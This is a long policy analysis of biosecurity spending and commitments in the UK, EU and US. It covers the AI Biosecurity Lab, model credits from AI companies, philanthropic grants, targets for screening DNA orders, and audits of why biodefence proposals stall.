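The government says it has made progress on all 15 outcomes and will meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. It is judging its own work, and some of its commitments are easy to meet. The target for hospital sequencing was "up to" 30 trusts, so 18 counts as progress rather than a shortfall. The government also does not publish some of its work for national security reasons, so its defences could be better than the public record suggests.

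Even so, outsiders can learn more about this strategy than about most American ones. In the American commentary *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, Mauroni calls the US government "remarkably bad" at publishing follow-up reports on its own plans. After the first of the two British reports, King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued that the real test had always been whether ministers would match their ambition with investment and a coordinated way of working.

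### Where the large sums go

The largest investments are in buildings. In June 2025 the environment ministry, Defra, announced £1 billion for a new National Biosecurity Centre at Weybridge in Surrey, where government scientists study animal diseases (*Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*, 2025). The UK government has since added £580 million for a laboratory at Porton Down, the main military research site, and £250 million during this Parliament for a third centre, which brings the total to £1.83 billion. The summary of the government's document places the third centre at Harwell, but the rest of the document refers to UKHSA's planned campus at Harlow.

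Progress has been slow. By July 2026 the Weybridge project had a main contractor and had begun work on interim facilities, but main construction had not started. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng*, a Vietnamese news report, gives 2033–34 as the year the centre will start operating, three years after the strategy's target date. UKHSA was still waiting for final approval of its business case for Harlow.

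The three sites would be useful against an engineered pathogen, and the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* presents them as a response to the full range of biological threats. But the case for Weybridge depends mainly on animal diseases, including those that can spread to people. The sites belong with BARDA and the American stockpile as general biodefence, as does the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, which has around £1 billion for vaccines, surveillance and testing.

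The easiest programme to check, and one of the smallest, is UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*, a competition in which companies and academics could bid for up to £2 million. Entries were due by 10 June 2026. UK Defence Innovation ran it for the Cabinet Office with money from the Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government budget for security threats. Entrants could propose ways to detect natural or engineered pathogens, uses of AI in vaccines and treatments, or protective systems that don't depend on drugs. Which projects won is unconfirmed. The Integrated Security Fund has allocated £15 million to filling gaps in biological security.

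### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government announced the lab on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the announcement. The lab will initially use the most capable AI systems to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will work with UKHSA, Dstl and the animal health agency, and with the medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed drugs. Unlike any line in the American health accounts, its stated remit includes risks "enabled by advances in AI".

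The Cabinet Office puts the lab's backing at "up to £300mn", but only a third of that is public money:

- The government will provide £100 million.
- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, through its Rosalind biodefence programme.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also collaborate with the lab, but the announcement does not give a monetary value for their help. DeepMind's offer is tentative, since it "will look to provide" access to its models.

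Some press reports blurred the distinction between cash and credits. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* describes the credits correctly in one place but elsewhere says that £200 million "will be invested" in the lab. Reid's (2026) *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in India, distinguished between the two, though the reprint changed pounds to euros.

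The companies set the prices at which the lab will use up its credits, and the extra computing may cost them much less than those prices suggest. Credits could pay for analysing thousands of sequences or proposing vaccine designs, but not for virologists' salaries, laboratory equipment or clinical trials. The lab will need some of these, or partners who have them, to turn its designs into products. Unless philanthropists contribute, as the government hopes they will, the money for this has to come out of the £100 million.

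The announcement answers some of the questions that a funded programme has to answer:

| Question | Answer in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Legal form | An independent, non-profit organisation |
| Director | None named |
| Site | None named |
| Start date | None given |
| Public money | £100 million |
| Period of spending | None given |
| First deliverables | Two areas of work, with no product, target or date |
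| Outside advice | A scientific advisory committee, with details to follow |
| New money | Not stated |

The most important missing detail is the period the £100 million covers. Over three years, the lab would get about £33 million a year, which could support a substantial research institute. Over ten years, it would get £10 million a year, leaving little for laboratory work after it had hired AI specialists.

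The UK government has been more specific in another case. Its *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* promises up to £60 million over six years for two laboratories, and names the public funder, the universities and a lead professor. UKRI, the national research funding body, says each laboratory will get about £8 million at first, with more after an assessment in autumn 2026. Only about £16 million of the £60 million was therefore firm at the start, and the rest depended on later decisions.

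It is also unconfirmed whether the lab's £100 million is new money or part of the £115 million investment that the UK government reported in July. That investment is in defences against threats from AI, and would cover both the use of AI in biological security and the risks from autonomous AI agents. If the lab's money is part of that sum, ministers mostly gave a name in October to money they had already announced. Otherwise, the two total £215 million, though not all of it is for biology.

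Parliament also has to approve the spending. The lab will probably get its money, because a British government with a majority rarely loses such a vote. But to add money before April 2027, ministers would normally need a supplementary estimate, a request to Parliament to change the current year's budgets. A large grant to a new body outside government may also need the Treasury's consent as "novel" spending.

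Reid sees a pattern in which Britain sets up institutions outside its existing departments to study and use AI. Independence could let the lab pay more than the civil service, hire quickly and accept donations. The disadvantage is that it isn't yet clear which minister or senior official would answer to Parliament if the lab failed. The Cabinet Office announced the lab without saying which department will pay the grant.

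The lab will also depend on companies whose models are part of the reason for having it. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the Prime Minister on AI and now leads Anthropic's international affairs, welcomed the plan in Reid's story. Nothing suggests that the companies chose the lab's priorities. But a lab that relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for most of its computing would find it harder to criticise their models or choose a competitor's, so the terms of the credits should be public.

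### The rest of the October package

The lab was part of a package worth around £600 million. Most of the other money is for cyber defence, AI companies and research, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. A further £65 million is for biosecurity. CNA describes it as money for countermeasures, while Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says it will also pay for surveillance. Neither article says who will receive the money or over what period. Together with the £100 million for the lab, it brings biosecurity funding to £165 million, a little over a quarter of the package.

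The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has worked with its American counterpart CAISI, will get £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* calls this an additional investment, so this money, at least, is described as new. It is worth about $160 million at the exchange rate CNA used, or sixteen times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. The sum may cover several years, but even spread over five it would be more than three times CAISI's yearly limit, and it adds to the institute's existing budget.

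Biology is only one of the institute's subjects, and how much of the £120 million goes to biology is unconfirmed. Unlike CAISI, the institute still publishes. Its Frontier Trends Report of December 2025 covered AI and biology, and the government plans a second edition that will look further at what the leading models can do in biology.

More money for the institute should help the government understand how dangerous AI models are, but it would not detect an outbreak or produce a vaccine. The lab is supposed to help with both, but it has not started yet.

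### Earlier calls for a national centre

British researchers had been asking for a national biosecurity body for years. In August 2019 a group of experts met at the University of Oxford to prepare evidence for an official inquiry. In the resulting submission, Nelson and colleagues made four recommendations, including a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a National Centre for Biosecurity. Britain now has a council of that name and is building national biosecurity centres.

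The resemblance suggests that the submission may have influenced the strategy, particularly on the council, whose name is almost identical. But no public document credits the submission, and COVID-19 gave the government far stronger reasons to act during the four years between the two. The centres are also mainly government laboratories, which may not be what the Oxford group had in mind.

The link to the AI Biosecurity Lab is weaker still. The submission came three years before ChatGPT, and no earlier proposal for a non-profit with this combination of public money and company credits is known. Ministers may have got the idea from officials, the AI companies or their experience with the AI Security Institute. The announcement likens the lab's plans for recruiting from industry and universities to the institute's, which makes the institute the most visible model for the lab.

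### The European Union's screening law and health authority

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Most of it is meant to help European biotechnology companies, but it also covers biosecurity. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen orders for sequences of concern and check that customers had a legitimate use for them. The duties would also cover equipment for making DNA.

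This would be stronger in one respect than the White House policy of November 2026, because it would bind the suppliers themselves, whoever their customers were. It would also apply directly in all 27 member states, so suppliers would not face the differing local rules that Gammack fears in the United States.

The EU proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree on a text, and no final agreement was confirmed by early December 2026. They could change the screening duties or delay them. As with the American policy, suppliers would bear most of the cost, but public authorities would have to inspect them. It is unconfirmed whether those authorities would get extra money, or how far the duties would cover sequences that AI has redesigned to avoid detection.

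The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers bear the cost of testing, and the code provides no money for public defences.

That money comes mostly through the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department the Commission set up in September 2021 in response to COVID-19. Like BARDA, HERA supports the development of countermeasures and arranges for their purchase and storage. Its planned budget for 2022 to 2027 was €6 billion, about €1 billion a year.

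This too is general biodefence, and no part of the €6 billion is known to be reserved for AI-enabled threats. The plan ends in 2027, so the EU's next long-term budget will be the first chance for governments to consider today's AI models when deciding how much to spend on the authority.

### Does control of the budget speed things up?

British ministers can usually count on Parliament to pass their spending plans, while an American president may wait more than a year to find out whether Congress will fund his. Britain should therefore be able to turn announcements into programmes faster, and its record suggests that it does for some kinds of work.

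The two radar projects come closest to a direct comparison. Britain's went from a prototype in October 2024 to an operational tool by July 2026. CDC's first appeared in a budget request in May 2025, and 18 months later Congress had not confirmed the larger sum the President wanted for 2027. But the British tool mostly combines existing data, which is cheaper and simpler than sequencing samples from 20 airports. Britain's hospital sequencing is more like the American plan, and the government has made steady progress there too, expanding it to 18 sites.

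Large projects in Britain face fewer obstacles in Parliament than those in the United States face in Congress, but they still face plenty of others. At Weybridge, ministers could promise £1 billion without waiting for a legislature, yet they had to find contractors, settle designs and put up temporary buildings, and the centre will take about eight years to open. At Harlow, the delay has been inside the government, which has to approve the project's business case.

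The United States acted first on DNA screening, through conditions on its grants. British ministers chose voluntary guidance and were still considering legislation in July 2026. The EU's proposal would go furthest, but the European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to it.

There are only a few cases, and the programmes differ in size and purpose as well as in who controls the money, so we can't conclude that the British system caused the faster progress on the radar. A stable team with a published list of commitments may have mattered as much, and an American president could set up such a team without asking Congress for a large appropriation. The AI Biosecurity Lab will be a better test because it is new, expensive and explicitly about AI. If the government keeps to its yearly pattern, its next progress report will come out around July 2027. By then the lab should at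 least have a director, a budget for the year and some staff.

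## What companies and philanthropies pay for

OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the British lab mostly with computing, credits and access to their models, and much of AI companies' other support for biodefence takes the same form. The largest cash grant with a confirmed sum is $17.2 million, from OpenAI's foundation to SecureBio, a non-profit that also tests OpenAI's models. Philanthropies give mostly cash. They spend far less than governments but have paid for some of the groundwork on DNA screening and for many of the people who write proposals.

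### OpenAI's free model

OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme in May 2026. Approved developers get free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and help with launching what they build. Selected government teams in the United States and allied countries can also use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes several early users:

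- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds DNA-screening software, wants to test the model for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether it can help scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add it to a protein-engineering platform.
- CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, has access for its work on making vaccines faster.

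These are all plans. OpenAI has not said what the access is worth, and the programme has no known results. Some may appear later, since OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants how they will share their findings.

OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, has no budget either. OpenAI accepts that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, and suggests that governments fund facilities for validating results and support manufacturing capacity. Taxpayers would therefore pay for most of the expensive parts, while OpenAI supplied the AI.

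OpenAI also invests in biosecurity start-ups. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a month after backing Valthos, which makes biosecurity software. These investments may produce useful defences, but they aren't gifts, because OpenAI gets a stake in return. The $15 million is the total for the round, not OpenAI's share.

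Anthropic's plans are harder to establish. *Anthropic Eyes Pharma, Vaccines, Digital ID*, a newsletter article hostile to the company, reports that Anthropic's stock-market filings commit 5% of its equity to a fund for medicine, biosecurity and global health. The filings would be better evidence. The article also cites Reuters as saying that Anthropic would contribute mainly staff and credits to a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. Biosecurity's share of either sum is unconfirmed. Google DeepMind's clearest offer is its tentative one to the British lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the offer covers both Gemini and the company's specialised science models. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind has a programme like Rosalind.

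### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the foundation, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". He said the money covers biological threats, cyber security, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, but did not say how much would go to each or name any recipients. On 1 October the foundation's home page still linked to his essay as its latest news on the subject.

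SecureBio, the recipient, made the $17.2 million grant public in August. Its *Building a three day early warning* says the money will help it detect unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio currently takes 14 days to turn a sample into a result officials could act on. Within a year, it plans to cut that to three days, extend its swab programme to three more cities, and pay outside testers to look for gaps an attacker could exploit.

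Few of the proposals examined so far have targets this clear. The grant has a responsible organisation, an amount, a time period and a result that outsiders could check. It won't protect a whole country, which SecureBio says would take "significantly more money and effort". SecureBio hopes to show governments and philanthropists that such a system can work and what a larger one would cost.

### What a credit is worth

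In August 2026 OpenAI selected 14 organisations from more than 400 applicants for grants meant to spread the benefits of AI. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that the company committed $1 million in total, and that each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The cash averages about $71,000 per organisation, and the whole package would have a face value of $15 million if every recipient used all its credits. One recipient, NTI, will study what stops experts from sharing information about AI and biological risk across borders.

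The list price of credits can greatly overstate what they cost the company that gives them. Suppose a developer gives a laboratory $1 million in credits for its model, and running the model costs the developer 30 cents for each dollar of list price. The gift then costs the developer $300,000, or less if the laboratory leaves some credits unused.

The value of $1 million in credits to a laboratory depends on what it would otherwise have bought. If it had already planned to spend $100,000 on the model, the credits free that amount for wages or equipment. The other $900,000 in credits pays for analysis that the laboratory was unwilling or unable to buy at the list price. Credits can occasionally be worth more than their price, because a vetted laboratory may get a restricted model that it could not buy at all.

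Model credits are a poor substitute for cash when a programme needs physical goods. SecureBio had built enough laboratory capacity to process more than 80 samples a week, but it ran well below that because sequencing supplies were too expensive. Model credits could not have bought those supplies, nor can they buy a vaccine stockpile. Funders could make their contributions easier to compare by reporting cash separately from credits and stating how many credits recipients had used.

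### The philanthropies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main private funders. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million in total. That is about an eighth of the $2.2 billion that Congress gave BARDA for fiscal 2026 alone, including Project BioShield and pandemic influenza. The fund covers catastrophic biological risks in general, so its total doesn't measure AI-specific spending, and neither does BARDA's budget.

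Individual grants are more informative. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists several of the grants below. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes the Hewlett Foundation's grant.

| Funder | Recipient | Purpose | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio | Faster detection of outbreaks | $17.2 million |
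| Open Philanthropy | Council on Strategic Risks | Security research and policy | $6.53 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3.43 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia researchers | Whether AI exam scores reflect real laboratory ability | $3.4 million |
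| Open Philanthropy | University of Pretoria | Study of far-UVC light, which can disinfect air | $0.75 million |
| OpenAI | 14 organisations, including NTI | Various, mostly outside biosecurity | $1 million in total, plus credits |

Philanthropies pay for proposals as well as for the defences themselves. For example, the Bipartisan Commission proposed the Apollo Program, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion a year, and the Council on Strategic Risks published the review of Britain's strategy. A small funder may reasonably decide that persuading a government to spend billions will achieve more than spending its own millions. But this also helps explain why so few of the field's many proposals become programmes. The Hewlett grant is unusual because it pays for evidence on the main dispute about the threat, which is over the gap between the information models contain and what people can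 do with the models.

Sentinel Bio describes its projects without giving amounts. It helped pay for the laboratory trial of novices and has funded Fourth Eon. It also supports work on a credential that would let scientists prove their legitimacy once and use it with many suppliers. In November Monrad and colleagues announced that Tessa Alexanian, who built an open-source screening tool, would lead Sentinel's DNA programme. A second programme will deal with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens, which an attacker could use to avoid ordering DNA.

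### The 2030 targets for DNA suppliers

Sentinel's staff set out their screening strategy in "How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain", which IFP published in June 2026. The targets for 2030 are more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

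The 80% target draws on a model they developed with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, an attacker may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or order from one that does and hope to get past the screening. A supplier that catches the order may report the attacker to the police. An attacker who isn't stopped can try again.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why coverage matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, screening catches 90% of dangerous ones, and the attacker picks suppliers at random. The first order has a 28% chance of success: 20% from suppliers that don't screen and 8% from failed checks. An attacker who can keep trying without consequences has a 63% chance of success within three orders. But if half of all blocked orders end in an arrest or the attacker giving up, the chance of ever succeeding is about 44%.

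On the same assumptions, raising coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the attacker's chance only from 95% to 90%, while raising coverage from 70% to 80% reduces that chance from 54% to 44%. IFP's fuller model likewise shows that patchy screening has little benefit and that results improve rapidly once coverage exceeds 50 to 60%. The strategy treats 80% as a target, and the benefit doesn't jump at that level. High coverage hardly helps, however, if attackers can identify a supplier that doesn't screen.

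The target will be difficult to reach through the most obvious laws. Of roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Even if all three made screening compulsory and every company complied, only 69% of suppliers would be covered, so meeting the target would also depend on other countries or on companies that screen voluntarily. *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium had 40 members in ten countries in 2025. If all 40 sold gene-length DNA, they would make up about a fifth of these suppliers, though some non-members also screen.

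Cost should be a smaller obstacle. In a study that IFP cites, checking a customer with AI cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. The shortage of people may be harder to fix. The strategy counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis and calls for five times as many.

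### When governments follow private work

DNA screening comes closest to being a private practice that a government later adopted. Members of the consortium had screened orders at their own expense for more than a decade, using a shared protocol, before the 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. By then the companies had shown that screening was practical on an industrial scale. But the government was not simply copying them, because its own guidance had encouraged screening since 2010. It left suppliers to pay for the screening.

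In June 2025, Mackelprang proposed in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that, from 1 January 2026, federally funded buyers use only suppliers that had passed a third-party assessment. The White House adopted a version of the idea in November 2026, with a timetable that ends 21 months after the date she proposed. It is unconfirmed whether her paper influenced officials.

Philanthropists helped to start the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group whose members' fees now cover part of its costs. It has classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, to give suppliers a common standard for what to flag. In June IFP called the standard "ready for regulators to adopt" and said that no government had issued one with enough detail. No government is known to have adopted the consortium's work so far. NIST now has to maintain a federal list and could save a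 lot of work by using the consortium's, but it has not said publicly whether it will.

A tool can also be useful without a government's approval. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* describes how NTI set up both a screening tool, the Common Mechanism, and a separate organisation, IBBIS, to reduce biological risks internationally. Suppliers can use the tool now, but those that see no reason to screen will probably ignore it until a law or a customer requires screening.

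### Companies on both sides of the problem

Some critics object that AI companies increase the risk and then help decide how society should defend itself. A company that sells models has a reason to prefer defences that use them, and it may also gain customers. OpenAI also has a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). An agency that builds its work around a free model may find it hard to switch when the company starts charging.

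The same people and organisations also appear in several roles. Joshua Monrad co-founded Sentinel Bio and advises the OpenAI Foundation on biosecurity, according to the Institute for Progress' page about him. Sentinel funded Fourth Eon, which OpenAI then chose for its Rosalind programme. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, and none of this shows that anyone gave bad advice. But a government that consulted all of these organisations might hear fewer independent opinions than it thought.

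Another concern is that giving could reduce the pressure on companies to make their models safer or accept binding rules. OpenAI's executives have publicly called for federal safety rules, but Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political group that opposes rules it considers too restrictive. They donated personally, and the group's campaign isn't specifically about biosecurity, so this is weak evidence about the company's biodefence work, though it does show why critics look at more than the company's grants.

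Defenders of the companies reply that the companies have the models and the people who understand them best. Safeguards that block an attacker can also block a vaccine researcher, and only the developer can give a trusted laboratory wider access. Refusing the companies' help would not make their competitors' models less capable. These are good reasons to accept access and technical advice from the companies, but weaker reasons to let them choose which defences to fund, since designing a surveillance network or stocking a hospital requires other expertise.

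The SecureBio grant has some useful protections. SecureBio can spend the money only on its detection team, which has separate leadership and budgets from the team that tests AI models, and the terms don't limit what SecureBio can publish. In April, while the grant was still pending, the testing team released an assessment of GPT-5.5 that described weaknesses in its safeguards. That is encouraging, but one critical report can't rule out the team's criticism gradually softening. SecureBio also accepts payment from developers for some evaluations, which connects its testers to the companies more directly than this grant does.

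A stronger test would be for a group that receives no money from the developer to assess the same models. If SecureBio's findings became consistently milder than that group's after the grant, that would be a reason to worry. Funders could also pool their money and let an outside panel choose the recipients.

Researchers could also test the claim that defenders need these models by giving several teams the same defensive task, such as finding an engineered sequence among ordinary ones. Some teams would use GPT-Rosalind, some a competitor's model or a free one, and some no AI at all. Graders would not know which teams had used which tools. OpenAI says it wants to measure how its models affect defence, but it has published no such comparison for GPT-Rosalind.

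### The limits of self-reported giving

Funders decide what to disclose, and their figures are often hard to combine. The OpenAI Foundation has been more specific about its grants for medical and biological data than about its AI resilience funding. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in these grants and named some of the projects. The foundation has not published a comparable list of its biosecurity grants.

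Even a published sum can be ambiguous. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $2.32 million to Global Shield, an advocacy group, while Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* lists $2.17 million for what appears to be the same grant. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, may have paid only part of the total. Adding the two lists together would count most of the money twice.

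The grant to Global Shield is also listed under risks from advanced AI instead of biosecurity, so a search of the biosecurity category could miss it, while a search of the AI category could include work that has little to do with biology. American charities' tax returns can help confirm how much they paid and to whom, but the returns usually appear long after the announcements and won't show whether SecureBio has reached three days.

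## What audits and expert reviews say about why proposals stall

Government programmes get more outside review than private funders, which mostly report on themselves. A few bodies have tracked dozens of biodefence commitments. Nearly all of this work concerns biodefence in general, and much of it predates ChatGPT. It is still relevant to the AI proposals because they depend on the same agencies, budget process and White House offices.

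### Congress's auditor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023), a short summary of more than a decade of audits, reports that agencies had not implemented 21 of its 29 biodefence recommendations by March 2023. No later count is confirmed. The figure doesn't show how much progress agencies had made on the 21 or how much each one mattered, and some of the recommendations were made only in 2021.

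Several of the recommendations would have cost very little, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why they weren't carried out. One was for the health department to write down how officials should analyse the data agencies were submitting about their biodefence work. Another was for agencies to monitor the results of their emergency exercises so that they would notice recurring problems.

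GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) is a fuller audit of the first such strategy, which the White House issued in September 2018. The auditors compared the strategy and its plans with accepted practice for running work across agencies. They interviewed officials from eight agencies in two rounds, but could not interview the National Security Council's experts directly. Officials said they were unsure how decisions would be made, especially if closing a gap meant moving resources from one agency to another. GAO made four recommendations, and the health department agreed with all of them. The audit ended 17 months after the strategy came out, so it shows how the White House set up the work but offers little evidence of whether the country became safer.

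The health department was supposed to run the National Biodefense Strategy. It asked for $5 million to do so in fiscal 2020 but did not get it, according to HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*.

GAO has also examined whether anyone has an overall view of biodefence spending. Its *Biodefense* (2019) repeats a 2017 finding that the government could not use information about threats to set budget priorities across agencies. Congress later asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for a yearly analysis. OMB's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the President's request for fiscal 2023, before Congress set any funding, at about $11 billion across 16 departments and agencies. No GAO audit of that figure has been found. The $5 million for running the strategy would have been less than 0.05% of the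 request.

It would be hard to build a better total from public records. In 2026 GAO found that the budget office had not fully met 13 of 20 legal requirements for its public inventory of federal programmes. The inventory lists more than 2,600 programmes but omits defence ones, so it can't provide a complete count of biodefence.

GAO's *Improved Coordination Needed for HHS’s Emergency Preparedness Programs* (2026) examined two programmes that gave states and other jurisdictions almost $900 million in fiscal 2024 to prepare for health emergencies. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026), the auditors found that the programmes do not adequately track whether recipients could respond to an emergency. So even programmes with an owner and an appropriation can lack the records to show what capability the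 money bought. The auditors reviewed federal documents and examples from eight jurisdictions, which is too few to judge how ready the country is.

### The Commission's score for its own proposals

The best-known count comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021). In 2015 the Commission made 33 recommendations, divided into 87 action items, and judged that the government could carry out all of them within five years. The table shows the Commission's assessment as of January 2021.

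| Status | Action items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 3 | 3% |
| Some action | 56 | 64% |
| Emergency action during COVID-19 | 6 | 7% |
| No action | 22 | 25% |

This table can support either criticism or defence of the government, which had completed 3% of the programme and taken some action on three-quarters of it. "Some action" is a wide category, and the count gives a minor change in procedure the same weight as a major reform. The Commission also wrote the list against which it assessed the government.

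The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense launched an online tracker in April 2021 (*New Interactive Tracker to Provide Real-Time Updates on Federal Biodefense Actions*, 2021), but the tracker's current totals are unconfirmed. Those totals would be hard to compare with the first score because the Commission's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) replaced the old list with 36 recommendations and 185 action items.

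The 2021 report is more useful for its history of White House posts. The Obama administration abolished its senior biodefence position after the 2009 influenza pandemic faded, appointed a temporary coordinator when Ebola reached the United States, and then set up a directorate at the National Security Council. The first Trump administration closed that directorate and later had to appoint a coordinator for COVID-19. Biden brought the directorate back. Staff numbers have fallen steeply again since 2025.

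### Congressional researchers and a Livermore workshop

The Congressional Research Service has tracked the two policies that Trump ordered in May 2025, on DNA screening and high-risk research. Its brief of 16 November 2026 records both as issued. Both were still overdue in early July, so any count of stalled proposals depends heavily on its date.

The brief describes policies and sets out options for Congress, but it doesn't test whether agencies are enforcing anything. It says the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme that regulates a list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also says the main industry group for DNA suppliers hasn't yet decided how to fit the new screening policy into its own protocol.

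In March 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, held a two-day workshop for people from government, the armed forces, universities and companies. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarised the discussion in *Biosecurity 2026*. They describe the "stand down" of several national biosecurity institutions, including the central coordinating function at the White House, and presidential interest that has repeatedly surged and collapsed over nearly 30 years and six administrations. Participants stressed that the United States has plenty of plans but has failed to carry them out.

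The summary doesn't name speakers or record how many people held each view, so readers can't tell how many people "participants agreed" refers to. It also doesn't list closed offices or budgets. It is useful for the range of people present and for some views that run against the general pessimism. For example, participants agreed that the Trump administration had largely kept to the existing biodefence strategy, and that the strategy remained in force even as the institutions behind it shrank.

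CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, published a month before the workshop, is harsher. Its working group reviewed many earlier biodefence plans and concluded that the government had not fully funded or fully implemented any plan since 1996. But few large government plans of any kind would meet that standard.

### Five explanations

**Too many agencies share the authority.** This is the most common diagnosis, supported by both the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity*, which argues that piecemeal reform can't repair the system. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018), each agency negotiates its own request with the White House budget office, and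 several congressional subcommittees then decide on separate pieces. Nobody has to weigh spending on detection against spending on vaccines. If this is the main obstacle, work that needs several agencies should stall while work inside a single agency goes ahead.

CSIS proposes a White House office with power over the combined biodefence budget. In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Mauroni likes many of the CSIS recommendations but doesn't believe they have "a chance in hell" of adoption. Some people at Livermore feared that pooling the money could weaken biodefence, since preparations for deliberate attacks and for natural outbreaks would still compete for it.

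**Funding is approved one year at a time.** Company representatives at Livermore wanted to see steady demand before committing, and recommended that Congress fund the work for several years at once. If annual funding is why proposals stall, rules will go ahead while surveillance networks, stockpiles and specialist teams are delayed.

**Proposals lack a named agency or a cost.** *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) criticises the AI Action Plan for telling federal testers to evaluate models for biological risk without supplying funds, test protocols or any means of enforcement. If such omissions stop proposals, those that name an agency and a cost should be the most likely to get funded.

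**Proposals may stall because administrations change.** The main evidence is the Commission's history of White House posts. If this explanation is right, we should see work stop when a new president takes office and resume, if at all, under another name.

**Officials doubt the threat.** The Livermore participants thought that almost no terrorist organisation intends to use biological weapons, because terrorists want dramatic attacks that are quickly attributed to them. The Center for Global Security Research's (2026) reading list for the workshop includes an article in which Glenn Cross and Seth Carus try to counter alarmist accounts of state weapons programmes. On this explanation, governments will hold back until the evidence alarms them.

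The table compares these predictions with four of the cases examined earlier.

| Explanation | DNA rules | US model testing | CDC's Biothreat Radar | British AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split authority | Many agencies; 15 months late, then issued | One main agency, but public reports stopped | One agency; no confirmed 2027 money | Several bodies involved; £100 million announced |
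| One-year money | Issued without new money; NIST's testing has none identified | Up to $10 million for 2026, but public reports stopped | Waiting for Congress | Ministers can plan several years ahead |
| No owner or price | Owner but no price; issued | Owner, and a price from NTI; nothing reserved for biology | Owner and price; still waiting | Price but no director; announced |
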